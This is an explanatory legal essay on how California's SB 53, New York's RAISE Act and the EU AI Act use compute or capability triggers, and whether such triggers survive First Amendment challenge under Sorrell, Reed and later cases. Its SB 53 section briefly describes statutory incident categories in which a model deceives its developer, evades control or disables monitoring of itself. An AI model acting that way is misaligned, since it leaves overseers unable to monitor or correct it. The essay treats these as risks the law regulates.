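# Capability triggers in California, New York and EU AI law, and their exposure to free-speech challenge

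## What a capability trigger is and when a law counts as content-based

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California passed one in 2025 (SB 53), New York has the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains similar rules. They require some combination of risk assessments, published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. These duties are not meant for systems such as spam filters, so each law needs a rule for identifying the models that could be dangerous. A capability trigger is a rule of this kind that makes coverage, or a duty, depend on what a model can do or on the harm it could cause.

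In the United States, the choice of rule raises a constitutional question, because a phrase like "can explain how to make a nerve agent" describes a model by the information it can give, and courts distrust laws that single out information by its subject. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court treated a Vermont restriction on the sale and use of pharmacy records as a restriction on speech, and a developer could make the same argument against an AI safety law. No court appears to have ruled on SB 53 or the RAISE Act on this ground, so for now the argument has to rely on cases about other subjects, such as road signs and talk therapy.

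### Ways to pick out a dangerous model

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report sorts the candidate quantities into four groups.

- Properties of the developer, such as head count or revenue. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs.
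- Cost of the model, in money or in computing power.
- Properties of the model itself, usually test results. The analogy here is the US limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory checks by testing the toy.
- Impact, such as the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Statutes also set triggers by the size of the harm that legislators fear. SB 53's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Those numbers are clear, but *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out harms that fall below them, such as a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

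Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the trigger to the risk, so a law against misuse of dangerous capabilities should use tests for those capabilities. But test results are available only once the model exists, so they cannot trigger a duty about how to train it. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts, while user numbers are known only after release. There is also no agreement on which tests to trust. And if a company alone decides whether the law covers it, it may decide that it isn't covered, which is roughly what happened under an earlier New York AI rule.

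A drafter who cares most about tracking risk tends to favor capability tests, while one who wants a number that everyone can check early tends to favor computing-power thresholds. The free-speech question is another reason to use computing power, because a count of arithmetic operations has no subject matter.

### Training compute, and three hypothetical models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives it:

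training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 50 trillion tokens (5×10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 3×10^26 operations. Regulators have set their thresholds lower than that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the two best-known, 10^25 in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force.

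Suppose a developer with $600 million in annual revenue trains two models of this size, A and B. Model A can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon, but Model B cannot, perhaps because the developer kept the relevant biology out of its training data. A third model, C, is as capable as A but took only 8×10^24 operations to train (enough for 100 billion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens).

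| Model | Training compute | Expert-level help with a biological weapon | Over a 10^26 compute line? | Meets a capability test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3×10^26 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 8×10^24 | Yes | No | Yes |

A compute threshold covers B, which is harmless, but not C, which is dangerous and falls below even the EU's lower figure. A revenue threshold treats A and B the same because one company owns both. The capability test classifies all three correctly if someone runs it properly.

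How much this matters depends on how common models like C are. Bommasani and colleagues list reasons to expect more of them: better algorithms, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and a shift of computing power from training to inference (running the finished model). *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute-threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. But Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, argue in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that compute still tracks capability well. For any fixed amount of inference, they say, the model with more training tends to do better. They also think training compute is hard to game.

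The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a metric but recommends using it only as a first filter, then evaluating the model to decide what happens next. Arnold and Bernardo also want to combine compute with evaluations, and the California working group says that compute should not be used alone.

### Coverage triggers and duty triggers

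That two-step design contains two kinds of trigger. A coverage trigger determines which models or developers a law applies to. A duty trigger determines when a covered developer must assess or mitigate risks, file a report, or withhold a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the related point that compute and capability thresholds have distinct functions and do not substitute for each other. The EU's 10^25 figure, for instance, identifies a model for closer attention, and the provider must then evaluate it.

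SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained both triggers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes the bill as covering models that were trained with very large amounts of compute or had capabilities equivalent to those of such models. A covered developer could then certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling biological weapons that cause mass casualties. A developer that could not certify this had to take a different approach to safety. Such a law would cover both A and B and treat them differently only at the certification step. C might be covered under the "equivalent capabilities" wording.

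The same words carry different free-speech risks in a coverage clause and a duty clause. Suppose a law covers any model that "can give expert-level help with a biological weapon", and its only duty is to guard the model's files against theft. The developer and its model may still say everything they said before. But if a duty clause forbids the release of any model meeting that description, the state is keeping a model from the public because of what it could tell people, which is close to what free-speech law exists to police.

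This is an inference from the general cases; courts do not use the terms "coverage trigger" and "duty trigger". It is also limited, because a capability term in a coverage clause becomes more exposed to a free-speech challenge once the duties it triggers affect speech. The clause then determines who bears a speech burden based on what their models can output.

### Content, speakers and labels

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that bar to state and local governments. It does not bind private companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks in which a capability threshold triggers stronger controls. A company that holds back its own model under such a framework raises no First Amendment issue, but a state that writes the same threshold into a statute might.

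The modern definition of a content-based law comes from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court, citing Sorrell, held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. Gilbert, Arizona, allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet with no time limit. It limited signs directing people to a nonprofit's event to six square feet and allowed them only from 12 hours before the event to one hour after. A small church that met in borrowed buildings broke the limits and sued. The Court struck down the limits because they depended entirely on what a sign communicated. The town had no quarrel with churches, but that made no difference because a law can be content-based without favoring one viewpoint over another.

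*Reed* adds that some laws do this more subtly, by defining speech through "its function or purpose". A challenger to a capability trigger would rely on that phrase, since "helps someone build a weapon" describes a function. The state has a partial answer in *City of Austin v. Reagan Nat. Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022), where the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a rule is content-based whenever an official must read the sign to apply it. A trigger is therefore not content-based merely because someone must read a model's answers to grade them. Whether a law may then treat answers about pathogens differently from answers about poetry is a harder question, and Justice Thomas argued in dissent for the stricter "function or purpose" reading.

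Courts look at the text of a law before its justification. If the text draws lines by content, the law is content-based even if the motive was good. A law with neutral text can still count as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. This approach helps the state defend a compute threshold. The threshold is neutral on its face, so a challenger would have to argue that the legislature chose 10^26 because of what large models might tell people. The state would reply that it also fears what the models might do without any listener involved, such as breaking into computer systems.

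A speaker-based law burdens some speakers and spares others, which does not by itself make it invalid. In *Reed*, the Supreme Court said that strict review applies when a law's preference for certain speakers reflects a preference about content. The Court's example was a law limiting what newspapers may print, which could not avoid strict review just because it applied only to newspapers. A threshold based on revenue or compute looks much safer on this point, unless a challenger can show that it is a proxy for a judgment about what the covered developers' models say.

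All of this assumes that the law regulates somebody's speech, and whether a model's output counts as speech is disputed. Calling the law a product regulation will not settle the question. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors before the Supreme Court as a regulation of treatment. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation, argued that in her case the ban regulated speech. Eight justices agreed with her, and the Court wrote that the First Amendment "is no word game". The Court also left room for laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, and a state defending a frontier AI law would want to show that its law is one of these.

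Chiles brought an as-applied challenge, accepting that the ban had valid uses and objecting only to its use against her. In the same kind of challenge, the developer of model A could contest an order to withhold A without showing anything about model B. A facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole provision, is usually harder to win because the challenger must also account for the law's legitimate applications.

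### Compelled speech and the three tests

The First Amendment also protects against being made to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a law compelling a company to publish information about its own products regulates the company's speech, and that courts usually start by treating such a law as content-based because it dictates what the company must say. This matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act whether or not model output counts as protected speech, because both require developers to publish information. The outcome then depends on which of three tests the court applies.

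Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws by default. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive. Even assuming that traffic safety was a compelling interest, the town of Gilbert lost on tailoring because it could not explain why a sign pointing to a church distracted drivers more than a political one.

The Central Hudson test applies to commercial speech, a category that centres on advertising but has unclear boundaries. To pass the test, as some laws do, a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

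The Zauderer test is the most lenient. It covers compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and it upholds those that reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and are neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under this test survive, so much of the dispute is over whether it applies. Some judges would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements, which Sokhansanj and Arnold call a minority position.

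Models A, B and C illustrate a trade-off for drafters. A compute trigger is less likely than a capability trigger to bring on strict scrutiny. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the compute trigger would be harder to defend, because a law that burdens Model B and ignores Model C has the kind of mismatch that led the Supreme Court to strike down Gilbert's sign code. Preventing mass-casualty attacks is about as strong an interest as a state can claim, so the case would probably depend on how closely the law fits that interest, and a capability trigger fits it more closely.

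Commentators disagree about how courts would decide such cases. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most current AI proposals are content-based and fail strict scrutiny. His examples, however, are bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-provided expert advice, which are quite different from catastrophic-risk statutes. The Lawfare essay examines SB 1047 itself and concludes that courts should uphold similar laws, partly because tools for expression get weaker protection than speech.

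The First Amendment does not bind the European Union, whose own guarantee of free expression works differently. The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison because its drafters also had to decide which models to cover, but without the constraints of American doctrine. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international frontier AI rules share much of their approach to governance but differ in what they cover. The EU Act relies more on capability than a cautious American drafter might. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and it also lets the regulator consider benchmarks, evaluations of what a model can do, and its reach among users.

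## Sorrell v. IMS Health: how a rule on data sales became a rule on speech

American courts usually defer to legislatures on trade rules but examine speech rules much more closely. A company that dislikes a rule on a product, a trade or conduct therefore has good reason to relabel it as a rule about information or speech. The leading example is *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Vermont law on pharmacy records that the state had defended as ordinary commercial regulation.

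### What Vermont restricted

Drug manufacturers send salespeople, called detailers, to doctors' offices with samples and medical studies. Detailing is expensive, so companies mostly use it for profitable brand-name drugs still under patent. A detailer who knows what a doctor already prescribes can better judge whether the doctor might want a drug and how to pitch it. Pharmacies record who wrote each prescription, and many sell this information to "data miners", firms that analyze it and lease the results to manufacturers.

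In 2007 Vermont restricted this trade. Unless the doctor consented:

- pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses could not sell records that identified the prescriber;
- they could not let anyone use those records to market a prescription drug;
- drug manufacturers and marketers could not use the records for marketing.

"Marketing" included any activity used to influence a drug's sales or market share. The statute still let others use the same records for health care research, insurers' checks that prescriptions followed their preferred-drug lists, educational messages to patients and law enforcement. The same act also funded a program to advise doctors on cost-effective prescribing, partly by telling them about brand-name drugs whose patents had expired or soon would. Vermont had thus taken a side against drug makers in an argument over what doctors should prescribe, and its law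 kept the drug makers from using records that would help them make their case.

The legislature stated in the findings it enacted with the law that the goals of drug marketing often conflict with the goals of the state. It also complained that the "marketplace for ideas" about medicines was frequently one-sided, because brand-name companies could pay for expensive campaigns.

Three data miners and an association of brand-name manufacturers sued. The trial court upheld the law, but the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed. The First Circuit had already upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire, mainly by classifying them as restrictions on conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* (2011). The two appeals courts had classified functionally the same rule differently, and the Supreme Court took the case to settle the matter.

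### How the majority reasoned

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, started with the law's text. Vermont had told the lower courts that pharmacies could sell the records for any purpose except marketing. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, it argued instead that the law banned all sales outside the listed exceptions, which made the law look less like a rule against marketers. Kennedy accepted the new reading for the sake of argument but found that the exceptions still depended largely on what the buyer intended to say. Someone preparing educational messages could buy the records, but a detailer could not. The law therefore disfavored speech with a particular content (marketing) and particular speakers (drug manufacturers).

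The content Vermont objected to was in the buyer's later sales pitch. Kennedy faulted the state for deciding who could have prescription records according to what they would use them to say, not for treating those records differently from other data, such as grocery receipts.

Kennedy next looked at the law's effects and purpose. Manufacturers were essentially the data miners' only paying customers, and detailers almost always promoted brand-name drugs, so the burden fell almost entirely on manufacturers promoting those drugs. The legislative findings made clear that this was deliberate. He concluded that in practice the law discriminated by viewpoint, which courts treat as worse than discriminating by subject.

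He added a hypothetical that matters for laws with more neutral wording. A government that wants to frustrate an upcoming demonstration requires two years' notice for every parade permit. Although the rule mentions no topic or group, it would still be unconstitutional because its purpose is to suppress speech and the burden it imposes is unjustified.

Kennedy then addressed Vermont's argument that the law was a mere commercial regulation. He agreed that rules about commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and an ordinance against outdoor fires can stop someone from burning a flag. But Vermont's law did more than burden speech incidentally, because it was directed at certain content and certain speakers.

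Vermont also argued that the law only controlled access to information, and that pharmacies' records resemble government files because the government requires pharmacies to keep them. Kennedy replied that the records were in private hands and that pharmacies faced legal penalties for passing them on. He also accepted that the law burdened the data miners' and manufacturers' own speech.

Vermont's last argument was that selling, transferring and using data are conduct, not speech. The First Circuit had gone further and compared the records to beef jerky, a commodity with no special claim to constitutional protection. The lower courts in the Vermont case instead compared the law to a ban on selling cookbooks, laboratory results or train schedules. Kennedy wrote that the Court had already held "the creation and dissemination of information" to be speech under the First Amendment, citing cases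 about beer labels and credit reports.

People who cite *Sorrell* to show that data is speech rely on that passage, but the Court did not go that far. Kennedy found a "strong argument" that the prescription records were speech. Vermont had asked for an exception, and he said the Court did not need to decide whether to grant one. Even if the records were a mere commodity, he wrote, the law resembled a ban on trade magazines buying ink. Denying ink to one kind of publisher burdens what that publisher can say, even though ink isn't speech.

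Under the ink comparison, a challenger can treat a law as a restriction on speech without proving that the regulated thing is itself speech. The challenger must still show that the law withholds that thing from particular speakers or for particular kinds of speech. A rule that limited everyone's ink to save water would not do so.

### Why Vermont's reasons failed, and what might have worked

Kennedy wrote that a finding of content and viewpoint discrimination ordinarily all but decides a case. Vermont asked for the more lenient review that applies to commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to choose between that review and a stricter one, or to decide whether all the affected speech was commercial, because the law failed either way. It asked only whether the law met the minimum required by Central Hudson, the test for commercial speech.

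The law's own exceptions undermined the state's most natural justification, medical privacy. Pharmacies could share the records with anyone for any reason except marketing, so the law did little for a doctor who wanted confidentiality. The consent provision didn't solve this problem, because a doctor who consented lost all control of the data, while one who refused still left it available to speakers the state preferred. The state also cited harassment by salespeople, and Kennedy replied that doctors can simply refuse to meet them.

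The state's other aim was to lower costs and improve public health, which it hoped to do by making detailers less persuasive and so changing what doctors prescribed. Kennedy objected to this method because a state may not burden speech out of fear that people will make bad decisions when given truthful information, least of all when the audience is trained doctors. Some Vermont doctors had called targeted detailing very helpful. The state never claimed that the detailers' statements were false or misleading, a claim that would have made its case much stronger.

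A state defending another law would use the opinion's limits. Kennedy wrote that fear that speech might persuade people gives no lawful basis for quieting it "absent circumstances far from those presented here". The Vermont doctors were choosing between lawful drugs, whereas *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which he cited, is the leading case on when a state may punish incitement to lawless action.

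He also wrote that a privacy law allowing sale or disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances would have presented "quite a different case", and gave the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, as an example. Vermont might therefore have saved its statute by restricting more information.

### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Kagan, thought the majority had misdescribed an ordinary economic regulation. In his view, the law's only effect on expression was to deprive drug companies of some data that would help them write better sales messages. It did not forbid or require anyone to say anything. It applied to an industry that governments had regulated heavily since 1906, and the data existed only because the government required pharmacies to collect it.

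Breyer's main objection was that "content-based" and "speaker-based" describe a great deal of normal regulation:

- Electricity regulators oversee what companies say about electricity.
- The Food and Drug Administration controls the labels on drugs but not on furniture. It can stop a manufacturer from suggesting an unapproved use of a drug to a doctor, while a researcher remains free to advise the doctor against that use.
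- A car dealership that obtains credit scores for loan applicants may not use such data to search for new customers.
- The main federal antitrust statute is aimed at monopolists.

He argued that if those features are enough for heightened review, judges will end up second-guessing economic policy. He compared this to the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when courts struck down labor and business laws in the name of economic liberty.

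Breyer also disputed the facts. In his view, the record had no evidence that pharmacies shared these data widely or that the state's own advisers used them to promote generic drugs, and Vermont's pharmacy rules already treated the data as confidential. He would have upheld the law even under the Central Hudson test. The majority had suggested a broader privacy statute, but Breyer pointed out that the question under Central Hudson is whether a more limited restriction would do, not a broader one.

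Kennedy partly answered the examples. A state may regulate the content of commercial speech for a neutral reason, such as a higher risk of fraud in one industry's price advertising. That covers much of drug labeling. It less clearly covers rules like the credit-score one, where nobody is deceived and the regulator simply dislikes a particular use of the data. Breyer's objection is strongest for these rules, and the majority opinion gives lower courts little help with it.

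### How far the case reaches

Commentators disagreed from the start about what the decision changed. Writing for a public-health audience in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc*, Cartwright-Smith and Lopez (2013) said that it changed the standard the Supreme Court had been using. The Washington Legal Foundation had filed a brief against Vermont, but its chief counsel's essay for the Cato Institute, *Sorrell v. IMS Health: Protecting Free Speech or Resurrecting Lochner?*, described the decision's implications for First Amendment doctrine as far from clear.

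The sharpest dispute is between two law professors. Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) argued that for practical purposes data is speech. When it is unclear whether the First Amendment covers something, she said, courts should look at why the government is regulating it. In her view, lawmakers worry about data because it can inform people and change their opinions. She concluded that a law that interferes with the creation of knowledge for that reason should have to pass First Amendment review, even if it regulates something as mechanical as automatic data collection.

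Neil Richards, in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015), read the case much more narrowly. He argued that Vermont lost because its law discriminated by content and viewpoint, and that the majority's approving reference to HIPAA shows a more even-handed privacy law would survive. He thought "is data speech?" was the wrong question, because so much of commerce now runs on information that legislatures could no longer regulate the economy if every rule about information were treated as a speech rule. Breyer had the same fear about a return to *Lochner*, but Richards thought the majority opinion, properly read, did not justify it.

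Richards describes more accurately what the Court decided, since Kennedy would not have needed the ink comparison if the records' status as speech had settled the case. But Bambauer better predicts how challengers will use the opinion, because she combines its broad sentence about creating and disseminating information with Kennedy's interest in legislative motive. Under her approach, a law that restricts information because of what people might learn would face constitutional review, though it could survive.

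### Later cases

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld another law about data. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and a group of its users argued that this burdened their speech. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then held that the law was content-neutral and satisfied intermediate scrutiny.

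The Court upheld the TikTok statute because China could use its control of ByteDance to collect sensitive data on some 170 million American users, a concern unrelated to what TikTok's videos say. Vermont, by contrast, withheld data because it would improve sales pitches. The TikTok statute singled out a speaker by name, but the Court found that foreign control and the scale of the data collection justified the special treatment.

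Congress had also feared that China would manipulate what Americans saw on the app, which is much closer to a concern about content. The Court avoided that problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the data-collection reason alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral. The Court also stressed its ruling was narrow, so other governments can't assume a security rationale will always work.

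Appeals courts have since had to decide how much a law's wording depends on content. The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act covers businesses whose online services children are likely to access. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that nobody could apply this definition without evaluating a service's content, and that the entire law was therefore unconstitutional. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, rejected the argument. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the definition has six separate indicators, and that some of them, such as data on the audience's demographics, can be assessed without looking at content. A business needs to meet only one. A coverage trigger that can be met without evaluating content is harder to strike down as a whole in a facial challenge.

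The same court accepted a relabeling argument seven months later, in Judge Tallman's opinion in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026). The case concerned SB 399, a California law that barred employers from punishing, or threatening to punish, workers who declined to attend a meeting or receive a message meant to convey the employer's opinion on religious or political matters. "Political matters" included whether to join a union. The penalty was $500 per employee for each violation, and workers could also sue for damages.

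California's defense resembled Vermont's. The state argued that SB 399 regulated only discipline, which is conduct, and left employers free to express any opinion. The panel disagreed because the law forbade disciplining workers for skipping a meeting only when the meeting carried certain messages. If an employer fires one worker for skipping a talk on forklift safety and another for skipping a talk against unionizing, the conduct is the same, but only the second firing violates SB 399. According to the National Law Review, the court explained that you can tell whether an employer broke the law only by looking at what the employer said. The trial court, the Eastern District of California (2025), had likewise reasoned that the prohibition depended solely on the subject discussed.

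This conflicts less than it seems to with the Supreme Court's decision about billboards in Austin, where the need to read a sign did not make a rule content-based. The Austin rule treated signs differently according to whether they advertised something on the same premises, so officials read a sign to find out about a location. Officials applying SB 399 would examine a meeting to find out its topic. Because they would have to examine the speech, the panel rejected California's claim that the law was only about conduct. It called the law content-based for a separate reason, which was that the law applied only to politics and religion.

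The panel also found the law speaker-based and applied strict scrutiny. California argued that workers are a "captive audience" because they depend on their employers for a living. Tallman answered that courts have used that idea where the government manages its own property, or for content-neutral rules about the time, place and manner of speech, but not to justify content-based limits on private speech. The ruling is a strong recent example of a court treating a law as a limit on speech even though it was labeled a regulation of conduct. It upholds a preliminary injunction, so California can't enforce SB 399 while the case continues, but there is no final judgment.

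### Three questions to ask of a law

*Sorrell* suggests three questions for predicting when a relabeling argument will succeed: whether the law's text singles out information by subject, whether it singles out speakers, and whether the legislative findings focus on what hearers will do with the information. No court has adopted these questions as a formal test, but they distinguish successful arguments from unsuccessful ones fairly well.

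| Law | Subject singled out? | Speakers singled out? | Aimed at what hearers will do? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vermont's prescription law | Yes, marketing | Yes, drug manufacturers | Yes, what doctors prescribe | Struck down |
| TikTok law | No, according to the Court | Yes, TikTok by name | Partly, but the Court relied on data collection | Upheld |
| California's SB 399 | Yes, politics and religion | Yes, employers | Less clearly; the state stressed workers' dependence on employers | Blocked for now |

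The question about subject matters most, because under *Reed* a yes alone makes a law content-based. *Sorrell* extends the inquiry to rules about things speakers need, such as data or ink, if access depends on what people will say. It is a poor guide to laws that compel publication, which have their own tests and recent cases. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) covers one of these cases, the Ninth Circuit's split ruling on climate reports.

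Singling out speakers is weaker evidence that a law targets their message. TikTok lost even though the statute named it, because the government could justify treating the company differently on grounds other than its message. Vermont had no comparable justification for singling out drug manufacturers, which it distinguished by their success at selling expensive drugs.

Deciding whether a law restricts speech because of what hearers might do requires reading its findings as well as its operative text, and the answer can be a matter of degree. *Sorrell* rules out reasons such as the fear that doctors will lawfully prescribe a costlier drug. The fear that someone will use information to commit a mass killing is closer to the reason a legislature would give for an AI safety law. It also concerns what hearers will do, but Kennedy's citation of *Brandenburg* leaves room to treat it differently.

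## California SB 53: compute decides who is covered, harm decides what they must report

California's legislature listed AI-enabled biological attacks among the dangers when it passed SB 53, a concern partly about what people will do with information. Governor Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Most of the law is a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code, beginning at section 22757.10. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

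SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and file reports. It doesn't set up a licensing system or forbid the release of dangerous models.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. That definition covers any large chatbot model but probably excludes a system trained only on protein structures, however much computing power the developer used.

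The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer that used 9×10^25 operations to train a base model and another 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning would reach 1.1×10^26 and be covered.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and compute the developer intends to use counts too. Coverage can therefore begin on the first day of training, long before anyone can test what the model can do.

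The text is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. The definition refers to the compute that "the person has used", which suggests that a light fine-tune doesn't make the company a frontier developer. Trade groups wanted a clause ending the original developer's duties where an unaffiliated company has substantially modified the model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing. The enacted law has no such clause.

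A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The committee said this extra tier was meant to put the stricter duties on companies with more resources. The trade groups replied that the governor's working group had cautioned against tests based on company size, because small companies can build risky models too.

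### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the law's duties refer back to "catastrophic risk". A risk qualifies only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of the model, would materially contribute to the harm.
- More than 50 people would be killed or seriously hurt, or property damage would exceed $1 billion. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.
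- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would do one of three listed things.

SB 53 lists three model behaviors. The first is giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of the model's developer or user.

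The weapons clause is the most directly open to a free-speech objection, because the model may do no more than give information to a person, who then does the harm. Under the other two clauses, the model itself acts. Some of those acts consist largely of words, since extortion needs a threat and theft by false pretense needs a lie, but criminal law already punishes humans for them.

The oversight condition also leaves a gap. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step as it writes the code for an attack on a power grid that kills more than 50 people. A human supervised the model throughout, so the cyberattack clause probably doesn't apply, even though the model made the attack possible. An earlier version of the bill would have included this case because it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

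### The exclusion for public information

The definition excludes some risks that meet all of those conditions. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. The most important exclusion is for information that a model outputs if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

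The committee's September analysis explains the definition by citing the governor's working group, which had told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what older technologies such as search engines already allow. In the committee's example, a search engine can point someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model can also combine that information and guide the user through making a new one.

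The exclusion covers a model that repeats a paragraph from a microbiology textbook, because that text is already public. If a model instead assembles scattered findings from forty papers into one working protocol and then corrects the user's mistakes, no public source offers that help in a "substantially similar form". The risk therefore still counts, even if every individual fact was public. A developer arguing that "it's all on the internet" would have to show that the finished instructions are there, not just the individual facts.

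SB 53's exemption for publicly accessible information doesn't count foundation models as sources, so a developer can't rely on another company's chatbot giving the same answer. Otherwise, once one company released a dangerous model, all the others could use its answers to claim the exemption. The text doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer counts once someone posts it on an ordinary website. It also doesn't define "publicly accessible", so it's unclear whether a paper behind a journal's paywall qualifies.

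The exclusion applies only to information. If an unsupervised model breaks into a hospital network using attack code that anyone can download, the exclusion does not apply, because the risk comes from what the model did.

In July 2025 an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce suggested leaving out "publicly available data" and "nonmaterial contribution", and the final text has an exclusion for each. The coalition also wanted to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but those stayed in.

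### Incidents that developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

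Only the deception clause applies before anybody has been hurt. It doesn't cover deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a laboratory that tests whether a model will lie doesn't have to report it when the model does. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that hides a failed test from its developer to finish a coding task probably wouldn't meet that requirement, but one that disables the monitoring of its own network access might.

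The duty in this clause depends on whether a model's deception was aimed at defeating its developer's controls, not on the subject of any message. Deception usually involves a false message, but tampering with a log file could meet the test as easily as a false statement could.

### Capability thresholds that companies set for themselves

SB 53 uses capability in section 22757.12(a)(2), not in deciding who is covered. That provision applies only to large frontier developers, who must each write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. One topic is the thresholds the developer uses to decide "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The framework must also explain how the developer chooses safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model.

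California doesn't set the thresholds. An earlier committee analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a July 16 hearing, quotes two that companies were already using. Google described a "critical capability level" at which a model could significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI described a high-risk threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The law doesn't require the companies to use the same thresholds, and its text doesn't obviously stop a company from choosing one that no model will ever reach.

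A threshold gains some legal force once a company publishes it, because a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that crosses its biology threshold, releasing such a model without them would violate the law. The developer could weaken the promise first, but if the change is material, it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

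A model's capabilities trigger this duty, but the company defines the trigger. California could defend this by pointing out that no official decided which answers are too dangerous. A challenger could reply that the state still requires the company to make that judgment and publish it.

### What developers publish and what they file privately

| Duty | Who has it | Where the information goes | When |
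| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Company website | At all times, with a yearly review |
| Basic transparency report: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | All frontier developers | Company website | By the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed |
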